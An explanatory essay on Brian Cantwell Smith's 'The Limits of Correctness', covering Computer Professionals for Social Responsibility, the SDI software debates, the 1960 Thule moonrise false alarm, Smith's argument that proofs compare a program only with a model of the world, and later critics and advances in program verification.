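# Brian Cantwell Smith's "The Limits of Correctness" and Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility

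## What was Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, and why did Smith write the essay?

In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), the computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith argued that no mathematical proof about a computer program can show that the program will do the right thing in the world, because the proof doesn't test the model of the world on which the program rests. He wrote the essay for a physicians' symposium on unintentional nuclear war. Smith had helped found Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), an American organisation that computer scientists formed a few years earlier because they were alarmed by the role of computers in nuclear weapons systems.

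A *program* is a set of step-by-step instructions for a computer. A *specification* is a formal statement of what the program must achieve, without saying how. In Smith's example of a milk delivery route, the specification is one delivery at each store over the shortest total distance, and the program has to give the route turn by turn. *Program verification* means proving mathematically that a program satisfies its specification. Its founding papers date from the 1960s. By 1985, according to Smith, the US Defense Department had spent many millions of dollars on it over ten years, and General Electric hoped to use it to keep bugs out of its washing machines.

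At the time, Smith worked in the Intelligent Systems Laboratory at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC). He was also affiliated with Stanford University's philosophy department and its Center for the Study of Language and Information, which he had helped to found.

### From a mailing list to an organisation

CPSR began at PARC. In 1981 a few researchers there set up an internal mailing list for people worried about nuclear war. One of them, Severo Ornstein, had started out working on the military's SAGE air-defence system. Stanford researchers and others from nearby companies soon joined the discussion. PARC was a likely place for this, according to *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020), a history that draws on CPSR's archives and on interviews with Smith and six other members. Military money dominated American computer science, and a job at PARC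 was a known way to avoid it. Management did not support the activism, but did not threaten anyone over it.

The group settled on its name at a meeting in Palo Alto in the summer of 1982. Early in 1983 it registered as a non-profit organisation, opened offices and started a newsletter. CPSR modelled itself on Physicians for Social Responsibility, a doctors' group that had existed since the 1960s, copying its structure of local chapters and its way of taking a moral position while speaking from professional expertise. As a non-profit, CPSR had to keep its work mainly educational and could not lobby for particular legislation.

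In 1982 Smith, as CPSR's first president, circulated a "General Statement" that members had argued over at their meetings. The final version was less alarmist than earlier drafts, but it still expressed particular alarm at "the increasing role that computers play in the threat of nuclear war" and deplored the use of members' own skills to build weapons for such a war. In an advertisement prepared for the *San Jose Mercury News*, CPSR explained more specifically that a computer failure, a human error, or both together could start a nuclear war by accident.

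Smith strongly favoured CPSR making technical arguments, especially about the limits of computing. Lucy Suchman, a PARC researcher who co-directed the Palo Alto chapter, often led discussions that questioned this approach. Members could argue that militarised computing was wrong or that it would not work. Computer scientists had special standing to make the second claim, and Finn and DuPont think CPSR's credibility came from it, because its members were experts who cast doubt on their own field's products at some risk to their jobs and contracts. But if engineers fix the fault, a technical objection no longer applies, while someone who thinks the weapon is wrong can still object to it.

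It is unclear whether Smith was still president of CPSR when he presented his argument in June 1985, so it would be a mistake to treat the essay as a presidential statement. The essay lists CPSR among his affiliations but mentions no office. Finn and DuPont call him the first president, as does *Brian Cantwell-Smith*, a short biography on the website Counterbalance, but neither gives an end date. Terry Winograd, another founding member, was president by the autumn of 1989.

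### Two military programmes and the 1984 critique

In 1983 the United States launched two programmes that gave CPSR its main targets. Their names are easy to confuse.

In March 1983, President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan to shoot down Soviet nuclear missiles in flight, popularly known as "Star Wars". It had its own office in the Pentagon and cost $22 billion over eight years. The Strategic Computing Initiative (SCI), run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent about $1 billion over ten years on artificial intelligence and advanced computers. The mailing list was two years older than either programme and was about nuclear war in general, so the chronology does not support CPSR's account, in its official notice of dissolution, of the organisation as a response to SCI and then to SDI. The Canadian legal site Slaw quotes the notice in *CPSR Wraps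 It Up*.

Ornstein, Smith and Suchman published a critique of SCI in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1984. A version appeared in February 1985 in the *Communications of the ACM*, the main journal of the American society for computing professionals, and the magazine *Computers and People* (1985) reprinted it that spring. They described DARPA's plan to spend $600 million over five years and demonstrate the results in three applications: an Army vehicle that could navigate and plan its actions by itself, a "pilot's associate" for the Air Force, and a battle management system for the Navy that would forecast events and weigh courses of action. DARPA's planners argued that modern warfare had become too fast and unpredictable, and promised machines that could adapt to "unanticipated enemy behavior in the field".

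The three critics responded to that promise by arguing that any computer system, with or without artificial intelligence, can respond appropriately only to a limited range of situations, and is most likely to act wrongly in situations nobody anticipated. They concluded that nobody should use such systems to make decisions where a mistake could be devastating. They also objected to DARPA's plan to steer computer science towards military goals by closely linking the research it would fund to military needs.

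Mark Stefik, a computer scientist at PARC, disagreed with the critics. He published his own assessment of the programme in 1985 and judged it basically sound. Finn and DuPont cite Stefik for the view that SCI could change computer science research for generations, which was what CPSR feared. They also report that DARPA's managers included the three military applications partly to satisfy generals and justify the programme to Congress. If that is right, the two sides were partly arguing about different things, since a researcher could accept everything the critics said about the reliability of battlefield AI and still want the money for vision, speech and faster machines.

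### Parnas's resignation and the debate at MIT

SDI raised a different difficulty, since nobody could try the system out before the war it was meant for. David Parnas, a software engineer at the University of Victoria in Canada, made this point famous. He was not a member of the peace movement, had worked on software for military aircraft, and did not object to weapons development as such. In 1985 he joined a panel advising the SDI office on the computing needed for "battle management", the work of tracking missiles and assigning weapons to them. He resigned on 28 June and sent eight short essays with his letter. He later published the essays as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985). *The New York Times* reported his resignation on 12 July in Charles Mohr's *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*.

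Parnas started from the goal Reagan had set, of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". To meet it, the country would need very high confidence that the software would work the first time. Several features of the task ruled that out in his view:

- Programmers would have to build in assumptions about enemy missiles and decoys, and the enemy could change these on the day.
- No one could say in advance which of the system's own sensors, computers and communication links would survive an attack.
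- No realistic test was possible. Military software normally becomes reliable through use and repair (Parnas mentions debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam), and this war would be over too quickly for repairs.

One of Parnas's eight essays deals with program verification. The proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines that performed well-defined mathematical tasks. The best techniques applied to programs that do one thing at a time, not to many processes sharing memory. In twenty years he had seen only one attempt to prove that a program would give the right answer after a hardware failure, and it relied on very unrealistic assumptions. He also distrusted long proofs that only their author reads. His more fundamental objection was that no one had a specification for SDI, and if someone wrote one, it might be wrong or incomplete. A program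 could then satisfy the specification and still not do what people expected, so Parnas wrote that he did not know what a proof would mean even if he had it.

Commander James Offutt of the SDI office, to whom Parnas had addressed the letter, told Mohr it was "probably true" that current ways of writing programs would not be reliable enough. But he said SDI was a research programme whose purpose was to find better ones, and he thought computer simulation could provide realistic testing. Others rejected the criticism outright, including the AI pioneer John McCarthy, who drafted a reply to Parnas and CPSR that July.

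That autumn CPSR's Boston chapter held a public debate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) titled "Star Wars: Can the Computing Requirements Be Met?" Parnas spoke against SDI together with Joseph Weizenbaum, the author of *Computer Power and Human Reason*. Danny Cohen, who chaired the panel Parnas had left, and Charles Seitz, one of its members, argued the other side. According to Kevin Bowyer's summary in *Video Review*, Weizenbaum mainly argued that nobody can write software to a specification that is unknowable in advance. Seitz replied that everything depended on the architecture. He said that engineers understood hierarchical systems well, and that a hierarchy divides naturally into modules they can build and test one at a time.

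The panel made its full case in December, in the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985). The members concluded that the software could be built with technology that could exist "within the next several years", but they also called battle management the paramount problem of strategic defence and wrote of "inflexible limits" on the complexity and reliability that software can achieve. They proposed a defence whose parts hardly depended on close coordination with one another, so that the programs would be simpler and engineers could infer how the whole would perform from trials of small parts. In the press report *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*, a Dr. Buchsbaum made a related argument, pointing to the American telephone network, which is more reliable than its components. Parnas answered that people use the telephone network all the time, and that no enemy is trying to make it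 fail.

Bowyer (2002), in *"Star Wars" Revisited*, a guide to teaching the debate to engineering students, judges Parnas's technical argument essentially correct and finds that Seitz's does not refute it. He says Parnas argued that the system could not be tested, and Seitz replied that it could be built. This is slightly unfair to the defenders, because trials of loosely connected parts do address testing, though only partly. Such trials can expose faults under attacks the testers anticipate, but Parnas was worried about unexpected ones.

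The two sides also had different standards of success. Parnas judged SDI by the standard Reagan had set. The Eastport panel did not expect early versions to be close to perfect, and thought it enough if they left Soviet planners unsure whether an attack would succeed. James Ionson, SDI's director of science and technology, was much bolder at an MIT forum on 21 October 1985, which CPSR's Boston chapter co-sponsored. The student newspaper *The Tech* reported that he predicted an 85 per cent chance of stopping all but one Soviet missile.

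### The Budapest symposium and the essay's printings

The International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War opened their fifth congress in Budapest on 28 June 1985, the day Parnas resigned. The congress ran until 1 July and included the Symposium on Unintentional Nuclear War, for which Smith had prepared his essay. He therefore cannot have been responding to the resignation, which reached the newspapers two weeks later.

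Smith was responding to military proposals for systems in which computers would decide on a launch within seconds, leaving no time for a person to step in, and to the apparent promise of program verification. Verification was just becoming known outside universities, and its practitioners spoke of proving programs "correct". A doctor or a politician who heard that phrase might well suppose that a proof could make an automatic launch system safe. Smith asked the physicians whether everyone could sleep more easily if all these systems could be proven correct. He immediately answered no, for reasons that anyone could understand, and his opening example was a false alarm in an American warning system in 1960.

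Smith had wanted CPSR to make this kind of argument, a technical one put to laypeople by someone with the standing to make it. Better tools could in principle answer most technical objections, including much of what Parnas wrote about verification, because it concerned the state of the art. Smith mentioned limits of that kind too, but concentrated on one that he thought no progress in proving programs would remove.

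The essay reached several audiences. *Computers and Society*, the newsletter of an ACM interest group, published it in 1985, and Stanford's Center for the Study of Language and Information issued it as report CSLI-85-36. In 1993 Timothy Colburn, James Fetzer and Terry Rankin reprinted it in *Program Verification*, an anthology on the philosophical dispute over proofs of program correctness. Rob Kling included it in the 1996 edition of *Computerization and Controversy*, a collection on the social effects of computing.

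### CPSR after the Cold War

CPSR was at its largest in 1988–89, with 3,100 paying members in 21 chapters. Then the Cold War ended, foundation grants became scarce and membership fell to 2,100 by 1991. In 1990 the new Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigned for civil liberties online, gave CPSR $275,000 to work on that cause, the largest donation in CPSR's history. The gift probably saved the organisation, but Winograd and Ornstein thought the new direction a mistake. Winograd complained that lawyers were doing most of the work, using legal and social arguments on which computer professionals had no special authority. Finn and DuPont see this turn as a change in what members meant by responsibility. CPSR had at first tried to limit technology, which it believed carried its own values and shaped society, but it increasingly treated technology as an instrument that good design and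 good policy could direct to good ends, and lobbied in Washington for its growth. They connect the change with the "digital utopianism" of Silicon Valley. CPSR still used some of its earlier arguments. When it opposed an expansion of the FBI's national crime database in the late 1980s, it objected on privacy grounds but also argued, as it had in the past, that the system was too unreliable and might flag innocent people. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's money had run out by 1994, and CPSR carried on with a shrinking membership until Doug Schuler announced its end in May 2013, in *CPSR dissolution and Gary Chapman, Winner of CPSR's Norbert Wiener Award*.

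## What does "The Limits of Correctness" argue?

"The Limits of Correctness" begins with a false alarm. On 5 October 1960, a new American radar station at Thule, in Greenland, reported a Soviet missile attack after picking up echoes from the rising moon. The station was part of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), whose computers calculated missile paths from radar echoes and sent warnings to NORAD, the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado Springs. In Smith's account, common sense prevented a disaster. The officers who conferred about the alarm knew that the system was brand new, international tension was not particularly high and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

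### The false alarm at Thule

Smith took the story from a book by Edmund Berkeley, who had relied on newspaper reports. The Air Force's own history, Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, since declassified, confirms the main facts but gives a different reason why nobody retaliated. Ray writes that the alarm reached level five, then the highest, and that NORAD's staff treated it as false because no predictions of where the missiles would land followed. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a study for the Pentagon by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, gives the same reason and does not mention Khrushchev. Donald MacKenzie's *Mechanizing Proof*, which the blog post *SAGE* (2011) quotes at length, gives both reasons. In MacKenzie's account, level five meant 99.9 per cent certainty of an attack, but the ellipses that would have marked the targets on NORAD's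 map in a real attack did not appear, and the officers also learned where Khrushchev was.

So the officers had evidence from the warning system itself as well as their common sense, and the episode was less a victory of people over a machine than Smith suggests. It is harder to say how close it came to disaster. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes "a frantic flap", while Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, points out that the staff calmly checked the system in some accounts and nearly panicked in others. Smith adds that an attempt to override the warning failed because an iceberg had cut an undersea telephone cable. Ray doesn't mention an iceberg, but he reports that fishing trawlers cut the system's cables.

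The cause of the alarm matters more for the argument. Each antenna at Thule sent out two fan-shaped beams, one above the other. A missile would cross the lower beam and then, seconds later, the upper one, as Electronics World's *Ballistic Missile Early Warning System* (1960) explained two months before the alarm. The moon took 20 minutes to move between the beams, according to Ray, although Wainstein and colleagues mention echoes in only one. The engineers had designed the radars for objects up to about 3,000 miles away, and MacKenzie says apparently none of them realised the radars would also detect the moon, almost a quarter of a million miles away. The software then treated repeated echoes from the moon as sightings of many objects.

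The planners could have known that the moon would reflect radar, because a team of American researchers had bounced radar off it in January 1946, as Project Diana's *Not the First* recounts. The Air Force's 1957 requirement for BMEWS, which Ray summarises, called for a system that would reject false alarms caused by meteors and atmospheric phenomena, but it did not list the moon.

### Four problems that Smith sets aside

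Smith wants to discuss one source of failure, the use of models, and he first names four others that he will not pursue.

- Complexity: verifiers could handle programs of up to several hundred lines, and SDI would need at least ten million.
- Human interaction: nobody can prove much about how people behave, so designers are tempted to leave people out, but people are also the ones who can override a mistake.
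- Levels of failure: a hospital can have perfectly sound beams and an operating-room door too narrow for a bed.
- Whose intention counts: the public wants peace, the president takes that to mean a strong defence, and several steps later a technician is writing a program to tell two volts from four. If "correct" means "as intended", it is unclear which of these people's intentions the program has to meet.

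One of Smith's examples, a false alarm at NORAD in November 1979, needs correcting. Software that simulated a Soviet attack, which NORAD was using to test its computers, somehow reached the live warning display, and NORAD could never reproduce the failure. Smith repeats the story that an operator had mounted a training tape by mistake. The press got that version from Pentagon briefings, and the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) calls it a distortion. The corrected account supports Smith's point better than the tape story does, since he wanted to show that a sound component can cause trouble in a large system that people keep changing.

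### Models, action and the world

Designers of a computer system start by forming a model of the problem. Smith uses "model" to mean a way of conceiving part of the world that picks out some features and ignores the rest. The designers of a system that gives patients drugs, for example, need a model of how fast the body absorbs them. They might treat the absorption rate as proportional to the patient's weight or body surface area, or as something more complicated that also depends on age and sex. People who make toasters have models in mind too, but programmers write an explicit description of their model into the machine, as rules and data, and the machine works by manipulating that description.

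Every model leaves things out. The designers of the drug system will take into account a patient's weight but not their taste in music. Smith does not consider this a defect, because anyone who tried to account for everything would be unable to act. But sometimes an omission matters. Traffic lights that sense cars by their metal often fail to detect bicycles. Smith once saw a tractor caught halfway across a junction when the lights changed, because they were timed for faster vehicles.

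Unlike a model, an action affects the world as it is, including whatever the model omits. A nurse who injects a drug, for example, injects it into the whole patient. Computers act on the world too, when they land aircraft or control missiles. Acting can also show people how good their model was. A factory robot reaching for a wheel on a conveyor belt can use cameras or force sensors to check that the wheel is where its model puts it. But to learn this way, the learner must be able to sense a mismatch and revise the model, and must have what Smith calls "the luxury of recovering from minor mistakes and failures". That luxury is missing in the case he cares about, an automatic system for launching nuclear weapons.

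Smith sums this up in a diagram with the computer on the left, the model in the middle and the world on the right. The computer deals with the world through the model, much as a person sees through a pair of glasses.

The relationship on the left, between computer and model, has a precise mathematical theory, which logicians confusingly call *model theory*. It deals with the conditions under which formal sentences are true in a given mathematical structure, and program verification grew out of it. Logicians take the structure as given, and the theory does not cover whether that structure resembles anything outside mathematics.

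Smith says that there is no theory of the relationship between model and world. One reason is that logicians developed most formal methods in the early twentieth century for mathematics and physics. In mathematics the gap between model and world hardly arises, because the subject matter consists of abstract structures. Another reason is that people who study the gap disagree about what a theory of it would look like, and even about whether it could be formal.

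Smith accepts that some models are better than others. He borrows Terry Winograd's idea of a "systematic domain", where people can clearly define the relevant objects and relationships in advance. Warehouse stock and the paths of aircraft approaching an airport come fairly close to this, but negotiations between hostile parties do not. Similarly, telephone companies can predict how many calls people will make, but not what they will say.

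### What a proof shows

To prove a program correct, the programmer needs a program and a specification, both written in the terms of the same model. Smith gives no formula, but his account comes to this. Within model M, every behaviour that program P allows satisfies specification S:

for every behaviour b that M can describe, if P allows b, then b satisfies S.

The world does not appear in this statement. If M contains missiles and meteors but no moon, then none of the behaviours b is a response to a moonrise. If the moon's echoes can appear in M at all, they appear as echoes of missiles, and a program that raises the alarm satisfies S. Smith therefore sees no reason to think that a proof would have revealed the problem at Thule.

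Smith thinks it "somewhere between misleading and immoral" to call such a result correctness. He proposes the name *relative consistency*, because the proof shows that two formal descriptions agree. If an attempted proof fails, the programmer learns that the two descriptions disagree but not which of them is wrong. In practice, programmers usually have to change both. The new name is slightly too weak, since the agreement is one-way. The program must never break the specification, but it need not do everything the specification permits.

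Smith's worked example is a program that splits a number into two factors. The specification requires the program, given C, to produce A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer writes a program that tries pairs of numbers until one works, then proves that the program meets the specification. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14, but the programmer expected 2 and 7. The proof is correct, but the programmer forgot to specify that neither factor can be 1. Adding A ≠ 1 and B ≠ 1 excludes that answer but still allows −1 and −14, whose product is also 14.

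Smith leaves the example there, but the obvious next repair creates a new problem. Requiring A and B to be whole numbers greater than 1 leaves 2 and 7 as the only factors of 14. The earlier specifications allowed too much, but no program can meet this one for every C, because a prime number such as 13 has no such factors. A programmer who tried to prove that the program always produces an answer would discover the fault. Some proofs show only that any answer the program does produce is right, and a program that searched forever for factors of 13 would pass. Somebody still has to decide what the program should do with primes, because arithmetic does not settle that.

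The fault in this example is a mismatch between the specification and what the programmer wanted, and it doesn't depend on the physical world. Smith thinks proofs are useful against faults of this sort, because constructing one forces people to spell out their model, and they often find bugs in the process.

### The refrigerator contract

The difficulty is greater with physical objects. Smith imagines a company that hires an outside supplier to build a refrigerator and needs a contract precise enough to guarantee that it will be happy with the result. The contract might require an internal temperature between 3 and 6 degrees Celsius, power consumption of no more than 200 watts, a manufacturing cost under $100 and a volume of half a cubic metre. A cool plastic bag could meet these terms, as could a machine that weighs more than a ton or one that flings out projectiles when somebody opens the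 door.

The contract is also too strict. A customer might put a running toaster inside the refrigerator and complain that the temperature is too high, or might turn the refrigerator upside down, take it into outer space, or just unplug it. Anyone would blame the way it was used rather than the refrigerator, but then the contract has to define proper use, which requires a model of the kitchen as well as the appliance.

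An *environment assumption* is a statement about a system's surroundings that a proof takes for granted, such as "the refrigerator is plugged in." Verifiers can write down such assumptions and prove that the program meets its specification whenever they hold, but they have to think of them first. At Thule, one environment assumption would have been that every echo comes from something within the radar's range, and it seems that nobody had thought to question it. Contracts between people work despite such gaps because the parties share a background of common sense, which Smith said the programs of his day lacked.

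### Simulation, reliability and judgement

Nobody can test a system in a real war, and Smith argues that a simulated war tests only how the program behaves in relation to a model, because people write simulations in terms of a model. That relation is the left-hand side of his diagram. If the designers of BMEWS had simulated an attack using their own list of what might appear in the sky, the simulation would have left out the moon too. A second team might have included it, but the test would still have compared one model with another. Smith had already made this argument when an official of the SDI office suggested simulation, within weeks of the Budapest symposium.

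Smith notes that people normally come to trust programs by using them. They accept a program because it has worked acceptably for a long time in the setting it was meant for, and they expect some failures. He calls this *reliability*, and regards a proof as at best extra insurance. The later history of BMEWS fits this description. Thule had been operating for less than a week when the moon set off the alarm, and the engineers then stopped the moon's echoes from reaching the computer. According to Ray, the next false alarms came from vehicles driving near the antennas and from signal generators that technicians used for maintenance. Then satellites and their fragments began to set off alarms, until the engineers installed another modification in July 1961. Smith doesn't mention this later history, but he ends his essay by predicting that "there will always be another moon-rise". SDI could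 not become reliable in this way without being tested in actual use, which he hoped would never happen.

Smith observes that people can also be reliable or unreliable, but nobody calls a person "correct". A soldier's instructions cannot cover everything that happens in a war, so the army relies on his judgement when they do not fit the situation. A court martial may even punish him for following an order to murder civilians.

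Smith expected some readers to suggest building responsibility into computers. He did not rule this out in principle. But nobody could say what makes people responsible, and he judged the artificial intelligence of 1985 to be as far from human reliability and responsibility "as mosquitos are from flying to the moon". His argument doesn't depend on that judgment. Even if somebody built a truly responsible computer in a thousand years, he wrote, it would still act on partial models and would sometimes do the wrong thing, as responsible people do.

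### Slowing the weapons down

Smith thinks that people should be able to override machines, but he does not recommend simply having a person make the final decision to launch. He says that a plan to have a person decide within seconds whether to annihilate Europe should make us as uneasy as a plan to have a computer do it, and for much the same reasons. The person also reasons from a partial model, and has no time to find out what is missing from it. He suggests that negotiators use arms treaties to slow the weapons systems down.

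The false alarm of November 1979 supports Smith on this point. In Robert Gates's account, which the National Security Archive quotes, a military assistant woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning and told him that the Soviet Union had launched 250 missiles. In a second call, Brzezinski heard that the number was 2,200. He knew that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, and was convinced that the United States had to hit back. One minute before he meant to telephone Carter, he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing. A person was in the loop, but he was ready to recommend the wrong decision until the third call.

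Slower weapons were a realistic idea. Wainstein and colleagues explain that the Strategic Air Command could launch its bombers on an ambiguous warning and then recall them, but missiles could not be recalled.

### Four separate claims

Smith moves quickly from logic to arms control, and his claims along the way rest on different kinds of support, so a reader can accept some and reject others.

1. A proof of correctness compares two formal descriptions. This is true by definition, and people who verify programs can agree to it without giving up anything except perhaps the word "correctness".
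2. The proof does not test how well the model fits the world. This follows, because both descriptions use the model's terms. It does not follow that the effort of constructing a proof never leads anyone to improve the model.
3. No theory exists of how models fit the world. This was a claim about the state of knowledge in 1985, and Smith supports it with only a few general reasons. Later research could make it false, and a proof would still compare the same two descriptions.
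4. Decisions with catastrophic stakes should therefore leave time and room for error. This is a practical judgement, and logic alone cannot establish it. Waiting has dangers of its own, since bombers that stay on the ground too long may not survive an attack, and Smith does not weigh these dangers against the risk of launching by mistake.

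## Does the argument survive its critics and forty years of program verification?

Smith joined a dispute about program verification that was already several years old. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, retell it and use it, and that nobody would do this for the long, dull proofs that verifiers produce. The philosopher James Fetzer (1988) argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* that people can verify an algorithm by deduction because it is a logical structure, but that no proof can guarantee the performance of a program running on a machine, because the running program is part of a causal process. Smith's argument would stand even if everyone had read the proof and the computer never broke down, because it concerns the model of the surroundings.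 De Millo and colleagues came close to this argument when they remarked in passing that requirements are informal and programs are formal, so somebody has to take an informal step from one to the other.

### McCarthy's defence of verification

John McCarthy's notes of July 1985 answer Parnas and CPSR without naming Smith. In *Computing for SDI* (1985), McCarthy insisted that no law of computer science limits the size of the programs that people can verify or make reliable. He proposed testing the SDI software in a simulated environment more demanding than the real one was likely to be. His example of success was the telephone company AT&T's switching program, which he put at about 10 million instructions. It worked when the company turned it on, although nobody had tested it from end to end. (Ten days later, in the draft *Statement on SDI* (1985), he put it at close to 50 million lines.)

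McCarthy was right that size sets no limit in principle, and Smith's main argument doesn't depend on size. But a simulated environment is a model. McCarthy wrote that verifiers would need the simulation too, so their proof would show that the software could handle the enemy as simulated. He also wanted programs that could adapt to uncertainty in the models of the surroundings and of enemy weapons. That is a useful answer to errors of a foreseen kind, such as a missile flying somewhat faster than expected, but not to unforeseen ones like the moon at Thule.

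Four years later McCarthy had a better answer. It was aimed at De Millo and colleagues and at Fetzer, but it bears more directly on Smith. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, an unfinished draft, borrowed a distinction from the philosophy of language, where commanding someone to do something differs from getting him to do it. He applied it to a program that controls landings at an airport:

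- The *illocutionary* specification relates the program's inputs, outputs and stored data. For example, the program must clear an aeroplane to land only after the previous one has left the runway. Whether the program meets this specification is a purely mathematical question.
- The *perlocutionary* specification is that the aeroplanes land safely. This also depends on accurate sensors, working radio links, obedient pilots and sound aircraft, and on there being no aeroplanes around that do not use the system.

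McCarthy thought that mathematics could reach safe landings too, if somebody supplied a mathematical theory of pilots and aeroplanes. He gives no formula, but the argument would have two steps. Call the program P, its illocutionary specification I, the theory of the airport T and safe landings L. The verifier proves:

P satisfies I;

if T and I are both true, then L is true.

It follows that aeroplanes land safely wherever T is true. A proof can therefore be about the world, and if Smith denied this, he overstated his case. But T is a model in Smith's sense, and neither proof tests whether it is accurate. If T omits the stray aeroplane, both proofs can succeed and two aircraft can still collide. McCarthy accepted that this kind of verification shares the philosophical problems of all applied mathematics. His distinction is still a practical improvement, because it puts the assumptions about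 the environment in one place, where someone who knows airports can look for what is missing.

### Ladkin's objections

In *Limiting Program Verification* (1996), Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist who studied accidents in computer-controlled aircraft, replied to Smith directly. He took Smith's opening question literally and answered that he would sleep more easily if someone had proved all those military systems correct, because a system with a valid proof of correctness is correct. This doesn't settle much, since Smith's complaint is about what verifiers mean by "correct". Ladkin agreed that a proof does not in general guarantee that a program will do what people intended, and said that almost everyone in software engineering accepts this, including verifiers. But he rejected Smith's explanation, that every program rests on a model and that every model distorts.

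Ladkin thinks Smith's argument requires "model" to mean a stand-in, a separate object that shares some properties with the real one and lacks others, like a scale aeroplane in a wind tunnel. A drug-dosing system does need a stand-in for the patient's body. But a person who says that a bowl holds five oranges is stating a fact about the bowl, not building a replica of it, and can use arithmetic to derive further facts. Requirements are also statements, which the finished system either fulfils or does not. Ladkin therefore concludes that some specifications can describe the world directly.

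Ladkin also denies that a description must distort its subject by leaving things out. Smith had written that all categorising does "a certain amount of violence" to its subject. Ladkin answers that the sentence "my jacket is red" is no less true for omitting the jacket's size, buttons or pockets.

I would be wrong to treat that answer as a quibble, a defender of Smith might say, but it misses the danger.

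A true description can still lead someone to a false conclusion if they assume it leaves out nothing relevant. The radar at Thule did receive echoes. The mistake was to treat a short list of possible causes as complete.

Ladkin's most philosophical objection comes from George Berkeley's criticism of John Locke. On the usual reading, Locke held that people perceive only ideas in their own minds, which outside objects cause. Berkeley asked how anyone could then know that the ideas resemble the objects. Ladkin makes the same argument about models. If designers had access to the world only through a model, they could never judge whether the model fitted it. Since they plainly can, they must have some direct access to the world, so in some cases they can put what they see straight into the specification.

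This objection works only against the claim that people are shut inside their models, which Smith doesn't make. His factory robot can check its model against the actual wheel. He worries about systems in which nobody has the chance to discover a mismatch in time. A designer who can look at the sky may still fail to anticipate everything that might appear in it.

Ladkin proposes to account for people with a conditional specification: if the operator follows the prescribed procedure, then the system behaves as required. This is as rigorous as any other specification, and Ladkin had formalised parts of the Airbus A320's operating manual. To account for broken hardware, the verifier similarly proves "either the hardware has failed or P" rather than just P, the condition the system should meet. If P turns out false, the owner knows to call a hardware engineer rather than a programmer.

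So Smith was too quick to say that not much can be specified about human behaviour. But a specification that assumes operators follow a procedure guarantees nothing if they don't. Ladkin admits that it may be hard to ensure they do, and rightly says this is not a question of logical rigour. Still, whether operators follow the procedure is what would matter to someone living under an automatic launch system.

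Ladkin also found a gap in Smith's argument. Smith said that nobody has a theory of how models fit the world, but to show that verification can never deliver what people intend, he would need to say that nobody could have one. With such a theory, Ladkin points out, a verifier could connect the specification to the model and the model to the world, and then drop the model. How much this would achieve depends on the theory. If it were empirical, like theories of drugs or radar, the verifier would rely on evidence for it as well as on proof.

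The systems that Ladkin thinks people can prove correct are mostly mathematical, such as a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two small whole numbers. Smith had already largely conceded these. Ladkin also includes trivial cases, and he used one against Fetzer in *Fetzer* (Ladkin, 2019), a post to a mailing list on system safety. If the specification is logically equivalent to "true", every program satisfies it, and the proof takes one step. This refutes the claim that verification is always impossible, but such a proof has no practical value.

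Ladkin also allows for what he calls boring systems, whose specifications contain only *safety properties*, meaning that certain bad things never happen. Such systems turned out to matter more than the name suggests. But he agrees that nobody may be able to establish precisely whether the drug dispenser or the missile warning system matches what its users want. He calls requirements "the logical weak point". He and Smith therefore disagree much more about why verification has limits than about where those limits lie.

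### Barwise's middle position

In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), the logician Jon Barwise tried to calm the quarrel over Fetzer's article. He accused both sides of confusing a mathematical model with the thing it models. A proof about a program is a proof about a model of a computer, and it applies to the real computer to the extent that the model fits. The same is true when an engineer calculates an area or an astronomer predicts an orbit. People usually can't prove that the model fits, but they can have good evidence that it does. Barwise thought the models of computers were better than most, because people built the machines and know how they work. He therefore rejected Fetzer's pessimism and considered verification extremely useful.

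Barwise then separated *program correctness* from *computer system correctness*. A computer system is correct only if the machine carries out its intended task in the world, so a full proof also needs a model of the surroundings, including the users, a point for which he cited Smith's essay. A model of a user might have to cover what she believes about the program, what she wants and how quickly she can handle a mouse. He wrote that modelling a computer or the solar system is "a piece of cake" by comparison. He added that many of the bugs in released software come from unforeseen situations, and that after a failure in a critical system there may be nobody left to correct the model.

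Barwise's agreement with Smith is not independent, since he thanks Smith for years of conversation about modelling. But his version of the argument is easier to defend. It relies only on the observation that evidence for some models is much better than for others, and that it tends to be weakest for models of people and enemies. It does not require that every description distort its subject, or that no theory can account for the gap between model and world.

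### From several hundred lines to 123 libraries

Smith wrote that proofs had covered programs of several hundred lines, while SDI would need at least ten million. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a proof for seL4, an operating system kernel, which is the core program that controls other programs' access to the machine. It had about 8,700 lines of C code, and the verification took about 20 person-years. The proof showed that the C code did what the specification required. It assumed that the compiler (the program that translates C into machine instructions), the hardware, the start-up code and some 600 lines of hand-written assembly code were correct. seL4 was far larger than any verified program Smith could have cited, but less than a thousandth of the size he gave for SDI.

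AI has since cut the labour of program verification. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced machine-checked proofs for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote the proofs in a collaboration with the company Theorem, starting from *fuzz tests*, small programs that feed a library vast numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned these tests into formal specifications and proved a result for every input below a size limit, whereas a fuzz test can try only some inputs.

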